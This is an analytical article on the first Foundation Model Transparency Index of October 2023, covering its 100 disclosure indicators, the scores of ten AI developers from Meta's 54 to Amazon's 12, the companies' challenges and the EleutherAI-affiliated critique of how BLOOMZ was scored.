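# The first Foundation Model Transparency Index of October 2023, the objections to it and its influence on policy

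## Why the index was made and how it scored companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard of what AI companies disclose to the public about their main models. Eight researchers from Stanford University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Princeton University released the first edition on October 18, 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. Meta scored highest, with 54, and the mean was 37.

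A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on very large amounts of data and others can adapt to many uses. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, powered a tutoring program at Khan Academy, a fraud detection tool at the payments company Stripe and an internal chatbot at the bank Morgan Stanley. Training such a model takes far more data and computing power than adapting one, so a handful of companies build the prominent models and thousands of others build on them. Those others often know only what the developer chooses to publish about its model.

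A composite index turns a concept that nobody can measure directly into a number. Its makers split the concept into measurable parts called indicators, score each country or company on every indicator and combine the scores. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries this way, and the organization Ranking Digital Rights has ranked technology companies with its Corporate Accountability Index. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that indexes can be reductive and overly subjective, because somebody has to choose the indicators and decide how much each one counts.

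In the index, "transparency" means disclosure by companies about how they build, test, release and monitor their models. AI researchers often use the word to mean explaining why a model produced a particular output, which the index does not assess. So a company could in principle earn all 100 points for a model whose inner workings nobody understands.

### The case for scoring companies

The index team thought that disclosure was declining just as the models' influence was growing. They wrote that social media companies' secrecy about how they moderated content and shared user data had contributed to the massacres of the Rohingya in Myanmar and to the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. They cited one source for each of these claims and did not argue them at length. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), warned that foundation models could become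 just as opaque and repeat the same failures. The comparison explains why the team wanted to act early, but it isn't evidence that AI will follow the same course.

The researchers behind the index used GPT-4 as their main example. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model in outline, as a Transformer (the standard design for language models) trained to predict the next piece of text on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did plan to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing those two concerns against the scientific value of openness. The index gives credit only for information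 that a company makes public, so part of the disagreement is about who should be told.

Bommasani and colleagues replied that secrecy does not remove the risks that the same companies openly acknowledge. In Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani also said that the team had designed most of the indicators so that they would not conflict with competitive interests or help anyone misuse a model. That is plausible for an indicator such as whether a company has a policy for retiring old models, but less plausible for the sources of training data, which the paper concedes closed developers may see as a key competitive advantage.

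Earlier efforts at transparency had relied on developers to document their own datasets and models using standard forms called datasheets and model cards, but uptake had been uneven. Bommasani and colleagues did the scoring themselves so that they could include companies that would never have volunteered and compare them. They hoped the comparison would embarrass the least transparent companies and give lawmakers a precise list of things to require. They also suspected that some companies hadn't disclosed certain information because nobody there had considered whether to do so.

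### The ten companies and their flagship models

In September 2023 the UK's competition regulator counted 160 foundation models from more than 50 organizations, but a small number of developers controlled most of the market. The index team chose ten companies using three principles. First, the companies had to have built the most influential models. Second, they had to vary in how they released models, what kinds of input and output their models handled, and whether they were start-ups or technology giants. Third, each had to be an established company, so that later editions could follow it over time.

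The team scored one flagship model per company, choosing the one it judged most prominent or capable based on the company's public descriptions. It also picked one main distribution channel per company for the questions about use.

| Company | Flagship model | Outside access, September 2023 | Main distribution channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | API | AI21 Studio |
| Amazon | Titan Text | API | Bedrock |
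| Anthropic | Claude 2 | API | Claude API |
| Cohere | Command | API | Cohere API |
| Google | PaLM 2 | API | PaLM API |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | Downloadable weights and data | Hugging Face Model Hub |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | None yet; API planned | Pi |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Downloadable weights | Microsoft Azure |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | API | OpenAI API |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Downloadable weights and data | Stability API |

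An API lets customers send requests to a model that stays on someone else's servers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model independently. The Foundation Model Transparency Index classed a developer as open if anyone could download its flagship model's weights. Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI were open by this definition, and the other seven were closed.

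The index scored one model per company, and companies do not treat all their models alike, so a score may not apply to a company's other models. OpenAI withheld most technical details of GPT-4 but published the weights of its speech model Whisper, along with many details about it. Its score would have been quite different if the index had assessed Whisper.

Hugging Face was scored on BLOOMZ, a model that came out of BigScience, an open research collaboration the company initiated and led from May 2021 to May 2022. The index was meant to track companies over time, so its text refers to Hugging Face, while its charts show BigScience's logo. The company's score therefore describes a collaboration whose express purpose was to widen access to language models, rather than an ordinary commercial product.

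The sample has other limits. Seven of the ten companies had their headquarters in the United States, and eight of the ten models took in text and produced text. The team left out some East Asian developers that it considered important enough to evaluate, in many cases because they had published too little for it to attempt an evaluation. The mean score of 37 therefore covers only ten selected companies and excludes some of the most opaque candidates.

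### The hundred indicators

The team drew its indicators from the research literature on AI and from public debate about digital technologies, including reporting practices in social media. It consulted outside researchers before finalizing the list. It sorted the indicators into three groups, ranging from what goes into building a model to the model's effects.

The 32 upstream indicators concern what went into the model. Ten are about data and seven are about data labor, the work of writing, labeling and cleaning training data. Another seven cover computing power, energy and environmental impact, and the rest cover training methods, outside access to the data, and steps to protect privacy and copyright. Typical indicators are whether the company discloses the size of the dataset, the wages of data workers and the carbon emissions from building the model.

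Some of the 33 model indicators are basic, such as "Is the model architecture disclosed?" Others cover what the model can and cannot do, the harm it might cause and what the developer has done to reduce that harm. For several of these topics, the team distinguished between describing something, demonstrating it with examples the general public can follow, and evaluating it with measurements. A company that briefly warns of biased text and other risks can earn the point for describing risks, but not the point for evaluating them.

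The 35 downstream indicators cover how a model is released and used. They include whether the company publishes a log of changes to the model, whether it explains how users can appeal penalties for breaking its rules, and whether it discloses how many people the model affects. Bommasani and colleagues emphasized this group more than earlier work on AI transparency had, arguing that AI affects society most directly through its use.

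Each indicator is worth one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators it has. Data labor has seven, while outside access to training data has two. A team that had divided the subject differently would have produced different totals.

A few indicators also reward actions as much as disclosures. Companies earn the "full external model access" point by releasing their weights, and an open release can also earn the point for a deprecation policy, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. These indicators favor open developers, but others favor closed ones. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), a launch post for the index, explains that a closed developer serving its model through its own API can see how customers use it, while an open developer has to get that information from whoever runs the downloaded copies. Open developers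 could therefore earn some of these points by stating plainly that they do not monitor use.

### From public documents to a score

The researchers used only information that the companies had made public as of September 15, 2023. They knew the companies might have told customers or governments more, but they were interested in accountability to the public, and using only public information let other people check the work.

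The researchers followed a fixed search protocol. They looked for a set of keywords for each indicator in a list of each company's central documents, such as technical reports, model cards and terms of service. They also ran Google searches restricted to the company's website, combining the model's name with each keyword, and read the first ten results. For example, they searched OpenAI's site for "gpt-4 energy" to find information on GPT-4's energy use. They used private browser windows so that their search history would not affect the results, and they kept archived copies of the pages they relied on. They stopped looking once a single piece of evidence fully justified a score. If they found nothing about a distribution channel, they could try the channel itself.

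Klyman told Stanford HAI that if this process did not find the information, "then the company hasn't been transparent about it." This is a defensible standard for public disclosure, because a fact that trained searchers cannot find is of little use to anyone else. But a zero can mean either that a company withheld the information or that it published it somewhere obscure.

The team scored ten companies on 100 indicators, for a total of 1,000 scores. Two researchers independently scored each company 0 or 1 on each indicator, and recorded the source and a written justification. They agreed on about 85 percent of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent each company its provisional scores, with the definitions, sources and justifications, and gave it two business weeks to respond in private. A company could cite only material that was already public on September 15,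 so it could not raise its score by publishing something new. All ten replied, and eight contested particular scores. After a further check, the team published all the scores, sources and justifications.

### What earned a point

To earn a point, a company had to explicitly state the information in its documentation or point to it from there. A vague statement, such as that data was "sourced from the Internet", earned no point for data sources. A company that named the type of chip it trained on but not the number earned no point for hardware.

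The authors were lenient within those limits. They usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point, and they read ambiguous passages in the company's favor. For some indicators, they accepted a justification for withholding the information. A company also generally earned the point by stating explicitly that it did not do something. For example, a developer that said it offered users no way to seek redress for harm would have scored on the redress indicator, though companies almost never made such admissions.

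The index scores companies on whether they disclose their practices, regardless of how good those practices are. In the authors' example, a company that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour scores on the wages indicator, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it scores zero. The index therefore cannot show which company treats its workers better, and the authors warned against reading it as a ranking of responsibility. They argued that disclosure comes first because a regulator who does not know what data workers earn cannot judge whether the pay is too low. They accepted the risk that companies might publish more about their practices without improving any of them.

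Scoring each indicator as zero or one left less room for personal judgment, but it also hid differences between companies. A company that just met the threshold for an indicator received the same point as one that far exceeded it, and a company that fell just short received the same zero as one that had published nothing. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in a machine learning journal, adds that many indicators reward written policies and documentation. Companies with large legal teams or dedicated documentation staff are therefore likely to do better, and a small company may have to spend proportionally more for the same score.

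The work had funding from Stanford HAI's Hoffman-Yee program and from the AI2050 program at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization. Bommasani and Longpre declared that they had taken part in BigScience and contributed to its model BLOOM. BLOOMZ, one of the models scored, derives from BLOOM, and the team often cited the BLOOM paper when scoring it. Longpre had also been a student researcher at Google in 2022 and was contributing to Cohere's volunteer research organization. Liang had been a postdoctoral researcher at Google until 2012, had consulted for Microsoft until May 2023 and was a co-founder of Together AI. Kapoor had worked at Meta until December 2020. The other four authors declared no ties to any of the ten companies.

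## What the companies' public documents showed

Meta came first in the October 2023 index with 54 points, and Amazon came last with 12. The table below breaks each total into the three groups of indicators. The figures for every company match the sums of the individual scores that Bommasani and colleagues published for all 100 indicators.

| Company | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total (of 100) |
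|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| Google | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Cohere | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Mean | 7.2 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 37 |

Differences of a point or two mean little, because the scorers initially disagreed on about 15 percent of the scores. A couple of judgment calls could have reversed the order of Meta and Hugging Face. The 42-point gap between Meta and Amazon is far too large to explain that way, though timing did count against Amazon. Titan Text was still in private preview, as Lazzaro (2023) reported in *Fortune*. Amazon also had no public interface by the cut-off date, so it could not earn the two points for what a company tells people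 as they use its model.

Companies with similar totals sometimes disclosed very different things. Meta and Hugging Face finished one point apart but scored the same on only 17 of the 32 upstream indicators. Hugging Face explained where its data came from and who had worked on it. Meta gave the training time, the energy used and the resulting carbon emissions. Meta also earned 7 of the 12 points for disclosing a model's risks and the developer's efforts to reduce them, while Hugging Face earned none.

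### What outsiders could not learn

Companies disclosed least about what went into their models. They earned 22.5 percent of the upstream points on average, compared with 43 percent of the model points and 45 percent of the downstream points. AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon earned no upstream points at all.

Only Hugging Face named its sources of training data precisely enough to earn the point. None of the ten companies gave a breakdown showing who had created the data, its copyright or license status, or whether it contained personal information. Hugging Face and Stability AI let outsiders search and download their data. For the other eight models, a novelist or photographer could not find out from the company's public documents whether their work was in the training data, even though copyright lawsuits over training data were already under way.

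In the summary of the October 2023 preprint, Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that no company described any steps to deal with copyrighted material in its data. But the preprint's detailed table gives Hugging Face a point for describing such steps, and the company's total of 53 includes that point. Bommasani and colleagues repeated both the summary and the table in the 2025 journal version.

The companies earned 17 percent of the points for data labor, and half of those points went to Hugging Face, whose model drew on data from volunteers. Only Hugging Face and Anthropic earned the point for wages, so readers could not tell from public documents what the other eight companies paid their data workers. Only Meta disclosed how much energy it had used to build its model. No company directly stated the total amount of computation precisely enough to earn the point for it, which surprised the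 researchers.

The companies scored lowest on impact, a set of seven downstream indicators, earning 11 percent of the points. No company disclosed how many people its model affected, or in which industries or countries. None published a usage report or described a way for users to seek redress for harm. A regulator could not tell from these documents whether people used a model mainly to draft emails or to screen job applicants.

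The few points for impact came partly from generous scoring. The three open developers each earned a point for disclosing downstream applications because Hugging Face's website lists public demonstration apps that use each model. The researchers called that list a poor proxy for the number of applications that depend on a model.

Companies disclosed much more about what their models could do than about the models' risks or how they reduced them. They earned 62 percent of the points for capabilities, 24 percent for risks and 26 percent for mitigations, the steps a developer takes to make a model less harmful. No company published a rigorous evaluation of several kinds of deliberate misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Four companies published evaluations of their mitigations, but none gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

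These percentages are only roughly comparable because some indicators were harder to satisfy than others. Limitations scored 60 percent, almost level with capabilities, but nine of the ten companies earned one of the three limitations points simply because outsiders could test the model. The indicators for giving examples that the general public could follow are more comparable. Eight companies gave such examples for capabilities, two for risks, two for mitigations and only one, Cohere, for limitations. (The preprint's summary says two companies demonstrated limitations, but the detailed scores list only Cohere.) The imbalance is therefore real, and Bommasani and colleagues worried that it could lead people to trust the models too much. It is unclear from the scores whether companies had skipped the missing evaluations or had done them and kept the results private.

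### How GPT-4 came third

OpenAI came third with GPT-4, whose architecture, size and training data it had refused to describe. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the model's score sheet from the index's next edition, gives a reason for each score. Its upstream and model scores match those of October 2023. For 15 of GPT-4's zeros, the scorers cited the refusal in OpenAI's technical report.

OpenAI earned only seven of the 32 upstream points, though no other closed developer earned as many. Its points came from narrower disclosures. The company said it had used automated classifiers and word lists to filter erotic text out of the training data, and had removed personal information where feasible. It outlined the stages of training and the purpose of each. It also described protections for data workers, such as mandated breaks and blurred images for those handling disturbing material. In the same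 footnote, OpenAI said it paid these workers a market wage, but it earned no point for wages because it gave no amount.

In the model group, OpenAI lost only three of the 33 points for withholding the architecture, size and components. It earned all five points for capabilities, with results from standard benchmarks and professional exams. It showed examples of harmful outputs and of the model refusing dangerous requests. It also discussed an outside evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organization.

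OpenAI scored 21 downstream points, the most of any company. It published rules for users, explained how it enforced them and gave users a way to appeal. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection published guidelines on how their models should behave.

The scorers were generous with some of these points. OpenAI received no point for evaluating deliberate misuse because the scorers found its tests neither quantitative nor rigorous enough, but it received the separate point for making those tests reproducible because it had published the prompts.

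Outside the upstream group, OpenAI earned 41 of 68 points, the highest score and one more than Meta's. It had documented its product and its rules for customers comparatively well but did not disclose how it built the model. This documentation is useful to a business deciding whether to use GPT-4, but much less useful to a researcher studying how the training data shaped the model. EleutherAI, an AI research group, objected that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product, and GPT-4's scores lend that objection some support.

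### Open and closed developers

The three open developers, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, finished first, second and fourth. They averaged 51 points, compared with 31 for the seven closed developers. Most of that gap came from the upstream group, where open developers earned 53 percent of the points and closed developers 9 percent. Every open developer's upstream score was at least twice that of the best closed developer.

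The index gives some credit for openness itself, which could explain this result. Two of the upstream indicators cover outside access to training data, and only Hugging Face and Stability AI earned those points. But excluding these indicators barely changes the gap, leaving open developers at 52 percent and closed developers at 10 percent, so the open developers had published more about how they built their models.

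The evidence is weaker for the other two groups of indicators. On the model indicators, open developers averaged 51 percent and closed developers 39 percent, but the medians were 48 and 45. On the downstream indicators, the averages were 49 and 43 percent, and leaving out Amazon raises the closed average to 47. The two highest downstream scores belonged to closed developers, OpenAI and Google.

Bommasani and colleagues considered the downstream result important because some people expected open developers, who have less control over how their models are used, to disclose less about use. The scores count against that expectation, and they also show that closed developers told the public little of what they could observe about use. But the open developers' lead of about two points out of 35 is too small to establish that they were better in this area.

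Closed developers led on 7 of the index's 23 topics, including capabilities, risks, mitigations and rules for users. Open developers led on 15, and the two groups tied on user data protection. The preprint's summary says open developers led on 17 topics, but the detailed scores do not support that figure. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that some closed developers had more resources or stronger incentives to work on risks, and that selling products built on their models gave them more reason to publish rules for users.

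Only three of the developers were open, so their averages depend heavily on each one, including Hugging Face, which scored 21 upstream points for BLOOMZ. The researchers cautioned that the results do not show that open developers in general are more transparent. The scores also cannot show that releasing the weights makes a company share more information, since a company inclined to share information may also be more inclined to release its model.

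### Whether every company could have disclosed more

Of the 100 indicators, 82 were met by at least one company and 71 by two or more. Bommasani and colleagues took this as evidence that all ten companies could disclose far more. They argued that when companies disclose the same information as their competitors, doing so is "unlikely to cause serious damage to their business", even if it has some cost.

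The 82 indicators combine the best disclosures of ten very different organizations. Eleven of them were each met by only one company, which in six cases was Hugging Face. It alone disclosed its data sources, how it had selected them, who employed its data workers, where those workers were, how it dealt with copyrighted data and how it decided whether to release the model. BigScience had set out to share its work, so its example is weak evidence of how much the same disclosures would harm a company that sells access to a secret model.

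A stricter test is to count only the 62 indicators that at least one closed developer met. Only open developers met the other 20, and 13 of those were upstream, where disclosure was poorest. The stricter count therefore weakens the argument there, but 62 is still 14 points above OpenAI's score and twice the average for closed developers. Most closed developers could have improved a lot by copying companies with a similar business.

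Disclosure can be riskier for one company than for a similar one. Anthropic earned the point for disclosing wages, but a competitor that paid its workers much less might face a scandal if it published its rates. A company that fears a copyright lawsuit has more to lose by describing its data than one that has cleared the rights. These risks may be good reasons to require disclosure, but they make companies less likely to follow a competitor that discloses voluntarily.

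The researchers' argument is strongest for routine documents. They described change logs, model cards and policies for retiring old models as straightforward improvements for the lowest scorers. AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon each lacked at least one of these, and publishing them seems unlikely to help a competitor.

A disclosure may be practical even if none of the ten companies made it. None of them reported government requests for user data, for instance, although social media companies already did. Another of the 18 indicators that no company met was whether outsiders could evaluate a model's mitigations. The scorers gave GPT-4 a zero on it because outsiders had no access to an early version of the model. That access might have been risky, because OpenAI had used the early version to show harmful answers that the released model refused to give.

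### Low scores and the White House commitments

Eight of the ten companies had recently promised the White House that they would be more open about their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI made voluntary commitments in July 2023, and Cohere and Stability AI followed in September. AI21 Labs and Hugging Face did not sign. The low scores might look like evidence that the companies that signed had broken their promises.

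The wording of the commitments does not support that conclusion. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, covering their capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and effects on society. But the promise applied only to models more powerful than any already released. The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the models a new one would have to surpass, and the index scored versions of all four. The promise would have covered Llama 2 and Inflection-1 only if they had surpassed those models too.

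The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set a lower threshold. It applied to models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself had produced. That still excluded the existing models from Cohere and Stability AI that the index scored.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also concluded, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), that the July commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. Bommasani and colleagues noted the same limits and urged companies to disclose more about their current models as well, because hundreds of products already depended on them.

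The July document opens with a broader statement that companies have a duty to test their AI systems and make the results public. A critic could fairly hold the companies to that principle, and their low scores on risks suggest that several fell short of it. But the statement set no deadline and did not specify what a company had to publish about a model already on the market.

The commitments also covered much less than the index. Neither text required companies to disclose the sources of their training data, the pay of data workers, the energy used in training or the number of people using a model. A company could have kept every promise for a new, more powerful model and still scored zero on most of the upstream indicators.

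## How companies and outside critics contested the scores

Eight of the ten companies privately disputed some of their scores before the index came out. On average, each contested 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points, for a total of about 70 challenges and a net gain of about 10 points. This raised the mean score of the ten companies from about 36 to 37. Lazzaro identified AI21 Labs and Google as the two companies that did not contest any scores.

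If the team had accepted every challenge, the mean score would have been about 43. So even by the companies' own account, they had disclosed on average less than half of what the index covered. That account may be incomplete, because the companies had only two weeks to respond and could cite only what was already public. They may also have disagreed with scores they did not contest.

The team had promised to keep the correspondence private, so the companies' individual arguments are unknown. Bommasani would not tell Lazzaro how Amazon had reacted to its low score. Bommasani and colleagues reported that they left most of the contested scores unchanged, and that companies often objected because they had misread an indicator's definition or the reason for a score. This is only the team's account, and the team also rewrote some definitions in response, which suggests that the original wording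 contributed to the misreadings.

All ten companies replied, perhaps partly because they were promised privacy. Those who engaged with the team included Aidan Gomez of Cohere, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, all chief executives at the time. Bommasani and colleagues stressed that taking part did not mean endorsing the index.

### Amazon's public objection

Amazon spokesperson Nathan Strauss said it was premature to score Titan Text while the model was still in private preview, according to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). Meta declined to comment to Axios, and OpenAI did not respond.

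Amazon made two versions of Titan Text generally available on November 29, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), six weeks after the index appeared. Strauss's objection is reasonable for the downstream indicators, since a company has little to report about the use of a product that few people can use. It is weaker for the upstream indicators, on which Amazon earned no points, because Amazon could have described how it built the preview version before releasing it widely. Leaving Amazon out would raise the mean only from 37 to about 40.

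The Stanford Daily's *The price of competition* (2023) reported pushback from companies that feared lawsuits and a loss of secrecy, but did not name them. It also quoted Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind, who wanted people to treat transparency as a capability rather than a compliance process. Mohamed did not dispute Google's score.

### Whether disclosure harms companies

The case against disclosure is that it helps competitors and could help people misuse a model. OpenAI had given competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, offered a more commercial interpretation in SiliconANGLE's *Stanford's AI transparency index shows foundational models are shrouded in secrecy*. Thurai thought OpenAI wanted to keep competitors from catching up and to avoid more questions about how businesses used its models.

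Bommasani told The Stanford Daily that the index covered "fairly basic information", and that transparency and competition conflicted less than they might because companies disclosed so little. David Demarest, a lecturer at Stanford's business school who had no part in the index, said disclosure can help a company by building trust. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argued that disclosure could help companies in the long run, because they expected journalists to expose harmful practices eventually and thought the harm often grew worse the longer a company hid it.

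But the researchers acknowledged that a company could suffer by disclosing first. If it published much more about its model's risks than its competitors did, investors might penalize it and regulators might examine it more closely. They argued that a legal requirement would reduce this disadvantage by making competitors disclose the same information. They did not recommend broad requirements for all companies, however, because rules that ignored differences in business models and resources could do substantial harm.

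Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to give regulators any information that would be too dangerous to publish. That is a sensible answer to the safety objection, but the index gave no credit for confidential disclosure.

Some outside critics thought the index was too accommodating to companies and said it was based on the industry's premise that nobody should press companies for disclosures that would hurt them commercially. The upstream indicators are evidence against this, since they cover data sources, computing power and other things that companies guard closely. The critics have a better case on the weighting, because disclosing training data sources earns one point, the same as publishing a change log.

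### The critique from open-model researchers

The most detailed outside critique appeared on October 26, 2023, eight days after the index. Lambert wrote *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. EleutherAI, which builds and releases open models, also published it and later posted a revised version.

The four critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ, the model scored for Hugging Face, or belonged to institutions that had. The BLOOMZ paper lists 19 authors, three of them affiliated with EleutherAI. The critics therefore knew the model well and had a stake in its score. Bommasani and Longpre, on the index team, also had ties to the collaboration behind BLOOMZ.

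The critics mainly objected that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They distinguished a model, which researchers build once and describe in a paper, from a hosted service, which a company maintains and governs through terms of service. In their view, many of the questions made sense only for a service. They thought GPT-4 would score zero on a transparency index designed for researchers, because OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it made the model.

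The criticism is right about much of the downstream group but not about the upstream indicators, which cover information a researcher would want. Hugging Face scored three times as many upstream points as OpenAI, but OpenAI made up most of the difference in the other two groups, so their total scores were much closer.

The critics also denied that writing about a model's possible harms makes a company more transparent. They compared it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The comparison fits a general warning that a model may produce biased text, which could earn a point for describing risks. It fits test results less well, because a developer that publishes measurements of how often its model gives dangerous advice tells its customers something they did not know.

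### Questions that did not fit BLOOMZ

The critics identified more than ten questions they considered inapplicable to BLOOMZ or to any research model released under a permissive license. Some were about the model's effects, and others were about user data or the enforcement of rules against users. Anyone can download BLOOMZ and run it privately, so Hugging Face cannot count all the people it affects or the industries that use it.

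The index team told the critics that a developer could earn points by stating that it did not store or sell user data. The critics replied that researchers could not be expected to deny in advance everything they might later be asked about. Both positions have some merit. An explicit statement is useful because readers cannot be sure what silence means, but the team could have marked some questions not applicable instead of scoring them zero.

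Some of these questions were relevant to Hugging Face, however. The team had chosen the company's Model Hub, an online service, as the distribution channel for BLOOMZ. It is reasonable to ask what Hugging Face does with the data of the Hub's users, even though it cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers.

The critics also disputed how the index treated BLOOMZ's license, a Responsible AI License (RAIL) that restricts how people may use the model. They said that the license answered several questions about permitted users and model behavior, and that BLOOMZ should have received at least seven more points. Their argument is stronger for rules on use than for rules on behavior, because a license sets out what people may do with a model but does not necessarily explain which requests the developer wants the model to refuse.

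The critics objected to several questions for other reasons:

- A developer that had received no government inquiries earned a zero unless it said so.
- A small company renting cloud computers might not know how much energy its training run had used.
- The index asked whether a developer disclosed a way to detect its model's output, although no reliable method existed for text at the time. The critics feared that this would encourage companies to promote detectors that did not work.

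In their original critique, the critics also mistakenly wrote that BLOOMZ had lost points on data labor because its named volunteers had not disclosed their wages or locations. Hugging Face had earned both points. The revised version on EleutherAI's site drops that passage, though a later sentence still refers to it.

### From 53 to 85

The critics re-scored BLOOMZ and published the results in a spreadsheet. They gave it 87 percent in the original post and 85 percent in the revised one, compared with 53 in the index. They did not explain in the post how they counted the questions they considered inapplicable, which could affect the percentage.

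| Method | BLOOMZ score |
|---|---|
| The index's score | 53 of 100 |
| Removing ten questions as inapplicable | At most 53 of 90 (59%) |
| Also adding the seven disputed license points | At most 60 of 90 (67%) |
| The critics' revised re-scoring | 85% |

Removing ten questions raises BLOOMZ's score by only about six percentage points. Even if BLOOMZ also received all seven license points, it would need about 17 more of the remaining 90 points to reach 85 percent. If BLOOMZ were instead given the ten points for those questions, it would score only 63 out of 100. Most of the gap between its score and 85 percent must therefore come from disagreements about what BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOMZ, had disclosed.

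Some of those disagreements concerned linked papers. The index gave BLOOMZ a zero for the indicator on who owned the computers used for training, but the critics said that the BLOOMZ paper named the owner and that the model's documentation linked to the paper near the top. They also said that BLOOMZ received no credit for extensive information about the data that was linked from the model card. They concluded that the index apparently did not count open-access papers at all.

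That conclusion is wrong, because the team's rules accepted linked documents and its scorers often cited the BLOOM paper. But those rules make the specific complaints more serious, because if a linked paper gave the information that an indicator required, the zero was an error by the index's own standard. The researchers acknowledged that when two scorers disagreed, one had often overlooked relevant information. If both overlooked the same paper, the team would have had no disagreement to investigate.

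Hugging Face had a chance to point out such errors because it was one of the eight companies that contested scores. The index paper lists Yacine Jernite, who had worked on BigScience's data governance, among the staff who engaged with the team. Because the correspondence is private, outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face failed to mention the papers or the team rejected them as evidence.

The choice of model may also have lowered the score. The critics thought the index team should have assessed BLOOM, which BigScience had built specifically to demonstrate transparent development. Much of the project's documentation described BLOOM, and they said the team had ignored a lot of it.

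The critics re-scored only BLOOMZ, so their 85 percent is not comparable with Meta's 54. Accepting licenses as policies and reading linked papers more generously might have raised other companies' scores too. The re-scoring is good evidence that Hugging Face's 53 may be too low, but it does not show how far ahead of the other companies Hugging Face should have been.

### How much open weights and data should count

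A developer that releases its model's weights and training data lets outsiders check its claims. The critics considered such releases central to transparency and objected that the index gave them too little credit. The first version of their critique said that the index did not reward the release of weights at all, but they later acknowledged that they had overlooked the point awarded for "full external model access".

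The index team replied that releasing weights earned points on six indicators, including those for a change log and a deprecation policy. The critics checked GPT-4's scores and found that OpenAI had earned five of the six without releasing the weights, so only one point depended on open weights. Two more points rewarded access to the training data, which brought the total for open weights and data to three out of 100.

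The critics' count is correct, and the weighting affects the ranking. If each of those three indicators had been worth five points instead of one, the same disclosures would have put Hugging Face first with 65 points out of a possible 112, followed by Stability AI with 59, Meta with 58 and OpenAI with 48.

There is no neutral way to decide how much each question in the index should count. Downloadable model weights are very valuable to a researcher who wants to test a model, but they do not reveal what data workers earned or how many people use the model. Critics pointed out that the index sometimes made a topic count more by splitting it into several questions, such as whether outsiders can search the training data and whether they can access it directly.

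### How reliable the scores were

The two scorers initially agreed on 85.2 percent of the 1,000 scores and resolved the other 148 or so, roughly 15 per company, through discussion.

The raw agreement rate makes the scoring look somewhat more reliable than it was. Most of the scores were zeros, so two people who assigned zeros and ones at random in the same proportions would still often have agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by calculating (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The index's kappa was 0.67, which implies a chance agreement of about 55 percent. Researchers conventionally call this level of kappa "substantial" agreement.

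If each company had 15 disputed scores and the team had settled each one by tossing a coin, a company's total would typically vary by about two points, and the gap between two companies by nearly three. The one-point gaps in the ranking between Meta and Hugging Face and between OpenAI and Stability AI would then mean nothing, and the four-point gap between AI21 Labs and Inflection would be doubtful.

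Discussion should settle disagreements between scorers better than tossing a coin, especially when one scorer has missed a document. The calculation therefore probably overstates the uncertainty from them. But it leaves out mistakes that both scorers made, which may have been a bigger problem, judging by the complaints about BLOOMZ.

When scorers disagreed on an indicator, the critics wanted the index to show it with error bars or a lower score. Error bars would have discouraged readers from treating Meta's one-point lead as meaningful, but they would not have resolved the larger dispute, because they would not show how the ranking depends on the choice and weighting of indicators. Lowering the score would have been unfair, since a company should not lose credit because one scorer overlooked its documentation.

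The critics also wrongly stated that the researchers had not reported how much the companies' replies changed the scores. The index paper gives the average gain, 1.25 points, and Lazzaro had reported it two days before the critique appeared. The critics were right that a list of which scores changed and why would have been useful. The researchers did not publish one, though they could have identified the changed indicators without quoting private correspondence.

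### Gaming and transparency-washing

The critics cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. They predicted that companies would hire staff to write documents addressing each indicator, whether or not the documents were useful. They called this a "pay-to-win game" that would favor large companies over independent researchers and start-ups. Lambert's original version added that adopting the index as regulation would be a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. The revised version omits that claim.

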